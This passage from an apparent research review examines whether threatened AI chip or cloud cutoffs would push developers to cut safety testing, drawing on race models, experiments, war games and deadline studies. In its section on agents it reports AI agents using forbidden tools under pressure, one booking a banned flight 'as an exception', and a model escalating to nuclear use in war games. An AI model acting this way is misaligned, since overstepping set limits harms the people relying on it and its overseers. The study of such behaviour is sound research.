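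The cutoff may also have no fixed date. If it has a 1 percent chance of arriving in each round, two safe developers have a 37 percent chance of completing their 100 rounds, compared with 51 percent for two unsafe developers who need 67. This difference favours unsafe developers as much as raising s from 1.5 to about 2.1 would. Unsafe behaviour now spreads at risks up to about 0.84, rather than 0.78. It goes against the developers' joint interest only when the risk is above about 0.52, rather than 0.33, and below that level they would also choose it jointly.

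### Releasing first

In Han and colleagues' race, developers have to finish a fixed amount of work. A developer with a finished model instead has to decide how long to keep improving it before release, which is closer to the decision in the calculation without rivals. When each developer would like to wait but gains by releasing just before the other, economists call the situation a preemption game.

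Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, analysed such a game between two firms. The first to release takes a share α of the market, more than half, and the other gets the rest. Quality rises with development time as 1 − e^(−γt), and the harm from a release falls as quality rises. A firm without a rival releases when its model's proportional rate of improvement has fallen to the firm's discount rate. A firm with a rival releases earlier, as soon as the larger share now is worth as much as the smaller share later with a better model. The larger α is, the earlier the firm releases.

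Qi's formulas can be used to compare how much a rival and a threatened cutoff each shorten a firm's wait before release. With the lone developer's earlier rates (γ = 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.02 a month), a firm without a rival again waits 6.5 months, or 3.3 months under a cutoff hazard of 0.10 a month. If it has a rival and the first to release gets 60 percent of the market, the wait drops to 1.7 months even without a threat, so a modest first-mover advantage shortens the wait more than the threat does.

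Adding the same hazard to the race, as extra discounting, shortens the competing firm's wait only from 1.7 to 1.1 months, because competition had already removed most of the wait that a threat could cut. In Qi's example, harm falls with the square of the remaining quality gap. The threat raises the harm from the lone firm's model from 0.15 to 3.7 percent of the harm from an unimproved model, a 25-fold increase. For the competing firm, harm doubles from 17 to 35 percent. The threat therefore multiplies harm most for a careful developer without rivals, but adds the most harm in a race.

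Qi also examined a rule that makes firms wait for a fixed period after they declare a model ready. If a firm cannot change the model during the wait, it declares readiness earlier by the same period, so the release date stays the same and the model is worse. A minimum standard that the model must meet avoids this problem. By the same reasoning, a supplier that makes continued supply conditional on safety work should ask for a test result rather than a number of weeks.

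### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

In Qi's game, society bears the harm. David Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that developers in a preemption game are no more careful when the disaster would destroy them too.

Two players can deploy an AI worth V at a cost I. It is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both players lose D. When the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

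- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

A player prefers leading to following when the first line exceeds the second. The term with D appears in both lines and cancels out, so the player deploys once V exceeds I/π, however bad the disaster would be. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

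With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, players deploy when V exceeds 12.5, although deployment is worthwhile only when V exceeds 37.5. Raising D to 1,000 lifts the second threshold to 262.5 but leaves the first at 12.5, so a worse disaster deters no one and widens the range of V in which players deploy even though it isn't worthwhile.

The whole result depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys with the same chance of disaster, so waiting protects no one. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that doesn't strike may avoid the war, so a larger D does make it hesitate.

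A cutoff could change this assumption. Suppose that, with probability q, it would stop both players before the rival deployed. Waiting might then prevent the disaster, and the threshold for deploying becomes (I + q(1 − π)D)/π. With D at 1,000 and q at 0.2, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 62.5. A threat against one player alone has no such effect, because the other would still deploy. This suggests that a threat to every developer's supply is less dangerous than a threat to one. That is again an inference, and it leaves out how the risk of a cutoff would itself make developers hurry.

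Players who trust themselves more than their rivals deploy even sooner. If a player believes its own AI has a 0.8 probability of being safe and its rival's has 0.75, leading carries what Tan calls a "saviour premium" of D times the difference between these probabilities, or 50 when D is 1,000. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy an AI of no commercial value just to stop the rival from going first. A developer with this view of its rivals would see a threatened cutoff as a threat to safety as well as to its business.

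*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about deterrence. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or in institutions' preparedness, rises steadily but more slowly. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

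The firms race if that risk is low. If it is high, endless racing can't be an equilibrium, and the firms can settle into pacing, in which they advance no faster than the safety threshold. In a middle range, either outcome can hold, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one worked example, the middle range runs from a hazard rate of 0.5 to 1.0.

In Tan's model, a cautious player can only hand the decision to its rival. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced firm, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer at once, and its rival may slow down too when it catches up. Which model fits better depends on how far ahead the leader is and how soon others would take the same step. Tan's assumption is more plausible when two developers are about to deploy equivalent AI models.

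Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms discount the future more, and a threat to end a firm's profits works like extra discounting. The effect exists only if the risk grows as the firms get further above the threshold, and even then it can be small. In the same example, where the hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9, their formulas imply that the discount rate would have to more than double before pacing broke down.

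A ban on new chips would not end a firm's profits, but it could still discourage pacing. A firm that pauses expects to resume once safety has caught up. If a ban arrived during the pause, it could freeze the firm's capability for good. In the model, firms can always resume, so this risk does not arise.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder to sustain. When progress stays hidden before deployment, a firm can build a lead before its rival notices, and at intermediate levels of risk pacing can be sustained only if that delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but the teams in their model choose only once. When firms can respond to each other, they need to see each other's progress. A threat that drives developers to hide their clusters would therefore make restraint harder even if it did not shorten anyone's schedule.

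### How much of the hurry comes from rivals

Most of these models show the direction of an effect but not its size. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calibrated a model of a race between three labs to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent.

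Gan measures caution by a hurdle, which is how much the total hazard must fall before a lab will accept one more month of delay. For racing labs the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. Ordinary discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. Each lab also counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, because its two rivals bear the rest, and this triples the 0.25 points to 0.75. The rest of the hurdle must come from competition for the commercial prize.

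That last step follows partly from how the model was set up, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would devote half their compute to research, as the scenario assumes. The contest's contribution to the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule also depends on whether it is removed first or second in the calculation. Removing it first closes more than 90 percent of the gap, while the average over both orders is 65 percent. That average falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

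If a total cutoff has a hazard of 1 percent a month and works like extra discounting, it adds 1 percentage point to the hurdle of labs that coordinate. The tripling makes this 3 points for three racing labs, which raises their hurdle from 8.3 to about 11.3 percent. If this inference is right, having rivals amplifies the effect of a threat, because each lab counts all of its own possible loss but only part of the danger it creates.

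Gan finds that if every lab raised the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the racing labs' chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent.

### Fewer chips to share

A threatened supply cutoff, if carried out, leaves developers with fewer resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied how resources affect a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and reducing the resources per firm always delays AGI.

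Extra resources can raise or lower the chance that AGI, once built, ends in catastrophe, and the direction changes at a critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can improve safety because each firm has enough to spend on both speed and safety, according to an account of the study by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. Taking resources away should then delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it comes. Above the critical number, taking resources away should delay AGI and also make it safer.

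The same number marks the point above which a firm expects to lose, rather than gain, from building AGI. Above it, the firm races anyway, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm it whether or not it took part.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both total speed and conditional risk. By contrast, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models players whose risky activity threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, two competitors are enough to create the danger, and additional players make everyone less reckless.

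Gan's model can be used to estimate roughly how losing new chips would affect a race. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a lab that halves its research share finishes only 4 months later, since its growing compute partly makes up for the cut. If a ban froze compute at its starting level, Gan's equations imply that labs with an unchanged research share would take about 32 months to finish instead of 18, and halving that share would add 13 months instead of 4. But the chance of catastrophe at the unchanged share would fall from 75 to roughly 63 percent, because there would be more time for safety research.

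With three labs, a shortage makes the race safer in Gan's model, but it can make the race more dangerous in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model if three labs count as few. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what safety work needs. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates every month as long as labs devote the same share of their compute to it, so a slower race allows more of it. In the other model, safety competes with speed for a firm's resources, and a poorer firm may cut both. Gan's assumption is a better fit for outside review, and the other is a better fit for large evaluations and retraining.

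Both results concern developers that already have fewer chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues vary how much each firm has, not how much it expects to lose, so their finding applies after a cutoff. They do not estimate what developers would do while waiting for one.

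## Laboratory experiments and war games

Race models assume that developers respond to incentives in certain ways. Experimenters can test some of those assumptions by giving people or AI models similar incentives and observing their choices. No known experiment has announced a supply cutoff to only some players, but several are similar enough to be informative.

### Playing the race for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play an online version of the round-based race model that Han and colleagues had published seven years earlier. Each participant ran an imaginary company and competed with one stranger. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also paid more straight away, earning 2.4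 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development.

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race would last nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. As in the original model, the probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of unsafe rounds. Its maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

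Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, both risk groups chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose unsafe development could expect only 6.8 units each, compared with 59 each for two who always chose safe development.

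The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent chose unsafe development more often, 64 percent of the time. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. In a regression that accounted for nationality, other personal traits and the pairing of players, the level of risk had no statistically significant effect.

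The more interesting results came from a search for patterns afterwards, so they suggest hypotheses for the next experiment more than they test any. The clearest comes from a simple regression, in which the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that would mean a 70 percent chance of choosing unsafe development. The link is weaker in a model that allows for lasting differences between pairs, where it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of it may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks all along.

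The evidence on falling behind, which gave the study its title, is weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). The effect shrinks and is no longer significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the player's choice in the first round. But after a player's own unsafe round, players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again. This may be because people who are always unsafe tend to be ahead as a result.

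The rules also limited setbacks to winners and tied players, so a trailing player who chose unsafe development risked nothing unless it led to a tie or a win. In reality, a developer can release a dangerous model without ever taking the lead.

The experiment's main limitation for the question of threatened cutoffs is that every group faced the same minimum of five rounds and the same 20 percent chance of ending, so it can't show whether people cut corners when they expect less time. The end of the race also isn't much like a supply cutoff, because whoever is ahead wins the prize, whereas a real cutoff might stop a developer before it had anything to release.

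The results suggest a second way a cutoff could lead developers to skip safety work, even without a deadline. A cutoff that hits only one developer leaves it behind a rival whose supply is secure. If trailing developers take more risks, that developer could accept more risk after the cutoff, and the rival might then do the same. The data support the rival's response somewhat better than the trailing developer's initial increase in risk. A rush to catch up could last as long as the developer thinks it has a chance and enough chips to try, whereas a rush to beat a deadline should end when the deadline passes.

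### Seconds of pressure and months of pressure

Other experimenters have varied the time allowed for decisions, usually by making some participants decide within seconds. *Risk, Time Pressure, and Selection Effects* (Kocher, Schindler and colleagues, 2019) lists such experiments on bargaining, guessing games, imitation, and choices with known or unknown odds. All of them assign people to time pressure at random. Random assignment matters because people who choose to work under tight deadlines may be bolder to begin with, so comparing them with people who don't could make their boldness look like an effect of the deadline.

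*Tempus fugit* (Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann, 2013) reports two experiments in which the effect of time pressure on risk-taking depended on whether a gamble offered gains, losses or both. Time pressure made no difference when people could only gain, and made them more cautious when they could only lose. When a gamble offered both gains and losses, people under pressure became more averse to the losses and also keener on the gains, and which of these showed up depended on how the experimenters described the gamble. Kocher and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry pay particular attention to their overall chance of at least breaking even.

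Releasing a half-tested model could bring both gains and losses, so the last result is the relevant one, and the direction of the effect depends on framing. A manager who hears that the project will be cancelled unless it ships by March may see shipping as breaking even and take considerable risks to do it. The same manager might hold back if thinking mainly about a disastrous release. Nobody has tested this on managers of AI projects, and its importance is easy to overstate.

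A bigger problem is that laboratory time limits restrict how long people can think, whereas a manager who expects a cutoff in six months has plenty of time to think, consult colleagues and work out the odds. The engineers run short of time for tests, because every week of testing uses up one of the remaining weeks of supply. The laboratory results may therefore apply to a decision made the night before the servers go off, but much less to a plan drawn up six months earlier.

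Finding no effect in the laboratory would also not rule out a large effect on a firm. In the earlier calculation, the lone developer halves its testing even though its attitude to risk never changes.

### War games

War games come closer to the right timescale because players make a series of decisions for a whole organisation. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to develop AI that would transform society. Teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, or technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort and takes a few other actions, some in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

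The company teams generally ended up racing. They emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority in their own decisions. If real companies do the same, a supplier that sets safety conditions can't rely on their assurances.

Chip supply disruptions also came up repeatedly. According to the facilitators, they slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable. This finding covers what happened after a disruption, not whether teams hurried beforehand because they expected one. When a race split the teams into national blocs, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, a response that most race models leave out.

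Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox argued in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), the first paper on the game, that role-play has a good record as a forecasting tool in fields such as business and politics. Forecasters in those fields can compare a game with what later happened, but nobody can yet check a game about a race to transformative AI this way.

There are more specific reasons for caution, most of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. During play, they also judged how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be, so a game in which racing ends badly partly reflects what they already believed. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from groups already interested in AI and its risks, and only four of the games were for AI companies. The rules put the teams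 in something like a race from the start, so it is unsurprising that they raced. The study had no otherwise identical games without supply disruptions for comparison. The games are useful for finding moves that a modeller might not think of, but they can't show how often a real developer would make them.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to comparing behavior with and without a deadline, although the players were AI models and the subject was nuclear war. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Nine games had no stated deadline, and in the other 12 the scenario set a time limit. Payne scored the players' actions on a scale where 125 means nuclear threats and posturing, 450 means the use of tactical nuclear weapons, and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war.

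One model, GPT-5.2, was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. The median of its highest scores was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every deadline game. Claude Sonnet 4 reached about 850 in both conditions, so it had little room to become more aggressive under a deadline. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the time limit, some after a player that was about to lose had escalated sharply.

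The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios. In one, the survival of the regime was at stake, which might drive a player to extremes with or without a time limit. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Escalating a war also differs from skipping a safety test. Still, GPT-5.2 took its most drastic steps when it was behind and running out of time, and a cutoff aimed at one developer could leave that developer both behind and short of time.

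### AI agents with a deadline

AI agents now do much of developers' own work, including a large part of the coding, so agents might skip some safety checks without any manager deciding to drop them. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents tasks with a safe tool, which always failed, and a forbidden one that would work. The researchers then sent up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. There were six kinds of pressure, including time pressure, with deadlines that shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. Across 12 models and all six kinds, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of cases without pressure and 46.9 percent with it. Among the newest models tested, the rate rose from 2 to 11 percent for OpenAI's o3, from 4 to 12 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 37 to 79 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every kind of pressure had some effect, but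 these averages don't show how much deadlines contributed. They may also overstate the effect of pressure in general, because an agent had at most 12 turns in which to use the forbidden tool without pressure, but up to 156 with the full series of messages.

In one example from *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) asked an agent to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning and forbade air travel. The fastest train would have arrived five hours late. The agent booked a flight "as an exception" when the request stressed urgency, but otherwise explained that no permitted route existed. In wider tests that mixed deadlines with other kinds of pressure, GPT-4o followed 55 percent of the rules, down from 71 percent, while completing a larger share of its tasks.

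The problem persists in newer models. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), which tested models in simulated financial settings, reports violation rates of roughly 8 to 11 percent for GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 and 18 to 30 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, depending on the source of pressure. No source consistently produced the most violations, and the test did not vary deadlines. Developers have since released more capable models.

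### The same race with a cutoff date

An experiment could test the claim directly at modest cost. The 2026 race is a good starting point, but it needs a finish line, because a cutoff matters only if it can stop a player from reaching it. If the prize went to the first player to complete 12 steps, a player who was always safe would need 12 rounds, and one who was always unsafe would need 8. The experimenters would randomly assign pairs of players to one of five versions of the game and announce any cutoff before the first round.

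| Announced cutoff | Unsafe rounds a player needs to finish | What a comparison with no cutoff would test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| After round 20, for both | 0 | Whether merely mentioning a date changes behaviour |
| After round 10, for both | 4 | Whether a date that gets in the way raises accepted risk |
| After round 10, for one player | 4 for that player, 0 for the rival | Whether a rival with secure supply hurries too |
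| After round 6, for both | Cannot finish | Whether players stop hurrying when the prize is out of reach |

The main measure would be accepted risk. If the maximum were 60 percent, four unsafe rounds out of ten would mean an accepted risk of 24 percent.

Two of the 2026 rules would have to change. Safe and unsafe rounds should pay the same, so that the only reason to be unsafe is speed. A setback should also cost a third person money, whether or not the unsafe player wins, to represent harm to the public.

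Some participants should play the same race alone. In the 2026 experiment, people made unsafe choices more than half the time even without the threat of a cutoff, which leaves limited room for a threat to increase them. A solo player who faces no cutoff has no reason to be unsafe, so any increase in unsafe choices after a cutoff is announced would come from the cutoff and not from a rival.

In the 2026 results, the share of unsafe choices varied between participants with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With that much variation, each version would need about 90 independent participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 10 points. Since partners influence each other, 90 pairs would be safer. The five versions with pairs and four solo versions would then take 1,260 people. Paying them at the 2026 rates, no more than £7 each, would cost less than £9,000.

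A further version could test whether the effect reverses when the threat is lifted. The experimenters would tell players that a cutoff will follow round 10 unless a coin toss after round 5 cancels it. Players might not return to safe development after a cancellation, because unsafe choices in the first round of the 2026 race tended to go with unsafe choices later, and each player would still be watching a rival who had got used to rushing.

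Even so, this game would last about 20 minutes, and players would choose "unsafe" by pressing a button. To find out whether people skip real tests, experimenters could hire small teams of programmers to build a piece of software in a week and give each team the same list of checks to run before handing it over. Half the teams would learn on Monday that their cloud account closes on Thursday night instead of Friday night. The experimenters could then count the checks each team ran and look for the faults it missed.

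## Statistical studies of organisations facing deadlines

Government agencies and research groups have worked to real deadlines for decades and kept records. Researchers can use these to compare the outcomes of hundreds or thousands of decisions made close to a deadline with those of decisions made further from one. The stakes are higher than in a 20-minute game, but nobody assigned these deadlines at random, and none of the organisations faced losing its computers.

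Time pressure in these studies comes from three sources that are easy to confuse. An organisation may face a penalty for being late. It may hold a resource, such as a budget, that expires on a fixed date whatever it does. Or it may have a rival that could finish first at any time. A threatened cutoff most resembles the expiring resource, but the best evidence on safety comes from studies of deadlines with penalties.

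### Drug reviews against the clock

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines companies may sell. Before 1992 it had no time limit for its reviews. Congress then let it charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return required it to meet deadlines. It had six months to review a priority drug, which treats something no existing drug treats well, and 12 months for any other, cut to 10 months after 1997. The agency had to finish 90% of reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

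Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadlines had more safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covered a longer period and also looked at what reviewers might have cut.

The deadlines changed when the agency approved drugs. Using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, Carpenter and colleagues estimated the hazard rate of approval for each month of review, meaning the rate at which drugs still under review were approved. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, this rate was eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines, the rate in month six had been unusually low. When the limit for other drugs moved from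 12 months to 10, the peak moved too, which is hard to explain unless the deadline caused it.

The drop after month six also suggests that a rush eases once the deadline has passed. A late review no longer counted towards the target, so officials had much less reason to hurry it.

Carpenter and colleagues studied the safety of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, comparing those approved in the last two months before their deadline with the rest. The ranges below are calculated from the study's standard errors.

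| Later event | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug label | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Withdrawal of one form or dosage of the drug, for any reason | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The first two results are statistically significant and the third is not. Safety alerts were also significantly more common for the drugs approved just before a deadline. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. If 2 percent of other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 6.9 would mean that about 12 percent of the drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn, with a range of 3 to 39 percent.

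The association between approval near a deadline and later problems could arise because difficult drugs take longer to review. A drug with worrying side effects is more likely to be still under review as the deadline approaches, and it might have caused trouble later however long the review took. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience. They also compared matched groups of similar drugs and tried windows other than two months. The results varied somewhat, but no version showed significantly fewer problems among drugs approved near a deadline. They acknowledge that unmeasured differences could still explain part of the association. It helps their case that the comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably also hard to review.

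Drugs the FDA reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts, than drugs it reviewed without them. Drugs approved just before a deadline also seemed less likely to get this review, but the difference was significant in only one of two models. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and inspectors described a last-minute rush to finish drug labels. An AI developer facing a deadline would also find it hard to fit in outside review.

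Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the agency had a stronger incentive to meet deadlines than to avoid bad approvals. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the penalty is quick, whereas a bad approval may take years to show up, if it ever does. A manager at an AI developer would face much the same imbalance when choosing between a certain loss of computing next month and an uncertain failure next year.

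One important difference is that an FDA official with doubts about a drug could meet the deadline by turning it down, which often just sent the work back to the company, while an AI developer that declines to release a doubtful model still loses its supply. The study covers only approved drugs, so it can't show how often officials met the deadline by turning a drug down.

### Dates with no penalty attached

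People also hurry to finish work by dates they face no penalty for missing. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) studied drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. December accounted for 18.64 percent of approvals, more than twice the 8.5 percent expected if they were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months and before each country's main holidays.

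Cohen and colleagues found these surges even where regulators had no explicit quotas or incentives that would explain them. Drugs approved in a surge were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, and the association was strongest for the drugs regulators had rushed most. They propose that regulators set themselves informal targets for the month or year and hurry to meet them before the break.

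This strengthens the case that haste causes some of the harm. How difficult a drug is to review affects how close the review comes to a six-month limit, but has much less effect on whether it ends in December. The objection still has some force, because officials choose which files to clear before the holidays.

AI developers already have launch dates, financial quarters and holidays, which makes the effect of a threatened cutoff harder to measure. A developer that cuts its testing short in December while expecting to lose its cloud provider in January might have done the same without the threat. A fair test would compare it with developers that faced the same calendar but had secure supply.

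Cohen and colleagues propose, among other remedies, a "holding tank" in which regulators would review some drugs from busy periods again before giving final approval. A developer could do the same with a model it had finished in a hurry, provided it still had machines for testing. If the cutoff left it with none, the second review would have to happen elsewhere.

Reviews can be faster without being worse, as ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) argues for the FDA, drawing on newer research about changes to the approval process. But a sudden cutoff is more likely to make an ordinary process run out of time than to lead someone to redesign it to be quick.

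### Budgets that expire

Most US government agencies have to commit their discretionary budget by September 30 or return the rest to the Treasury. On September 29, unspent money therefore has almost no other use, and an agency is better off buying something of little value than buying nothing.

Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, examined 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week of the fiscal year accounted for 8.7 percent of the spending, 4.9 times the average for other weeks. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told them about a call every September 30 at 9 p.m., when the fiscal year had just ended in the east, asking whether the officer could use some money in the three hours left. On the last day, spending on contracts under $100,000 was 75 percent higher in the Pacific time zone,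 which fits this account.

Liebman and Mahoney explain the year-end surge in spending with a model in which an agency holds some money back because it doesn't know what it will need later in the year. If no emergency comes, it has to spend the reserve before the money lapses. The surge was larger in years when Congress passed the budget late. A delay of ten weeks, about the average, added roughly 1 percentage point to the last month's share of spending, which was normally about 15 percent.

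The pattern has persisted. The Mercatus Center found that 16.3 percent of contract spending in fiscal years 2003 to 2015 fell in September, about twice what an even monthly split would give.

Liebman and Mahoney used official ratings of 686 large information technology projects, worth $130 billion, to test whether late purchases are worse. Projects begun in the last week of the fiscal year had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating. By value, 48.7 percent of last-week spending went to projects in the bottom two of five rating bands, against 8.6 percent in the rest of the year. When each project counts equally, the figures are 10.6 and 5.7 percent, so a few large, poorly rated projects account for much of the gap. The version published in 2017 has somewhat different numbers. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017) gives 25.79 percent for the lowest scores in the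 last week and 3.04 percent for the rest of the year.

Liebman and Mahoney checked several other explanations for the gap. To test whether it arose because the worst procurement offices also leave things late, they compared projects from the same office. The gap was about as large, though they could identify the office for only 41 percent of projects. They also tested whether officials give lower ratings to projects they remember as a September rush. Officials who had arrived recently, and were less likely to remember, gave similar ratings.

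The whole result still depends on those officials' judgement, which is a weakness. The separate scores for cost and punctuality show no significant difference. The data also exclude projects that had already ended, including any that agencies had cancelled. Leaving them out probably makes the gap look smaller than it was.

Federal News Network's *Study* (2010) presents the view of Ramji Balakrishnan, an accounting professor who had published research disputing the stereotype that late spending is wasteful. The project ratings are good evidence against his view for information technology purchases, but they cover no other kind.

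The late projects may have been worse because agencies put off their least useful projects until the end, or because they handled good projects badly in the rush. Only the second explanation resembles skipping a safety test, and Liebman and Mahoney can't say how much each contributed. They did find signs of haste. Contracts open to competition were 1.7 percentage points more likely to attract only one bid, from a base of 20 percent. Agencies also signed fewer contracts of a type that often needs extra layers of approval, apparently choosing other types to avoid the slow check. An AI developer short of time might similarly present a new model as a minor update if minor updates get lighter testing.

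#### When the money could carry over

The Department of Justice has special permission to move some unspent money into a fund for information technology and similar projects. If expiry causes the surge, the department's spending on these projects should surge little or not at all.

| Share of spending in the last week | Information technology | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
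| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

The department's other spending surged as usual, so its staff were not simply better at planning. This is the study's strongest evidence that expiry causes the rush and that removing expiry ends it.

There is much less evidence on quality. Only one of the department's 15 rated projects began in the last week, and it had the highest rating. One project is too few to show that carry-over improves quality, even though the comparison is statistically significant.

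In further simulations by Liebman and Mahoney, letting agencies keep unspent money for one extra month achieved 41 percent of the benefit of full carry-over, and four extra months achieved 90 percent. A grace period works because a new budget arrives on October 1, so the agency can draw on both the old money and the new. A developer about to lose its only cloud provider gets no new allocation, so a grace period would mostly postpone its deadline.

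In the same simulations, agencies that saw just a 25 percent chance of keeping their unspent money would achieve more than half of the benefit, because they would rather gamble on keeping the money than spend it on something nearly worthless. A developer close to release might not take that gamble, because it risks losing the whole project, while an agency risks only its least valuable purchases. In the earlier example of a total cutoff at month 3, the developer rushed once it put the probability of the cutoff above about 13 percent.

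#### Why this is the closest parallel

An expiring budget is like a threatened cutoff in that the organisation will lose the use of something after a certain date, however well it performs. The FDA's deadlines were different, because the agency kept its fees as long as it worked quickly enough.

Some supply cutoffs, such as a ban on new chip sales, end only a developer's chance to buy more chips. The year-end studies would predict a rush of hasty orders before such a ban, perhaps for the wrong chips or at poor prices. They give little reason to expect developers to run fewer tests on a model that is already trained.

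A developer about to lose its rented machines can't save the hours it has already paid for. This could help some safety work, because the developer could run automated evaluations in any idle hours at no extra cost. But in its last weeks of cloud access it could have too few people to design tests or read the results, much as agencies at the end of the year have money to spare but too few staff to look after every contract.

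The parallel is also imperfect because agencies get a new budget every year and have had decades to get used to the cycle, whereas a developer may face a cutoff only once. Agencies also have a motive to spend that developers lack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *End-Year DOD Contract Spending*, some analysts believe defence officials often use up their money to protect future budgets. If so, the expiry of funds alone would produce a smaller surge than the one in the data.

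### Scientists who might be scooped

Rivals create a third kind of pressure, which is unusually easy to see in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing crystals of a protein, firing X-rays at them, and adjusting a model of the protein until it fits the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystals or the model can give a better structure, and scientists have some discretion over when it is good enough. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides to stop testing.

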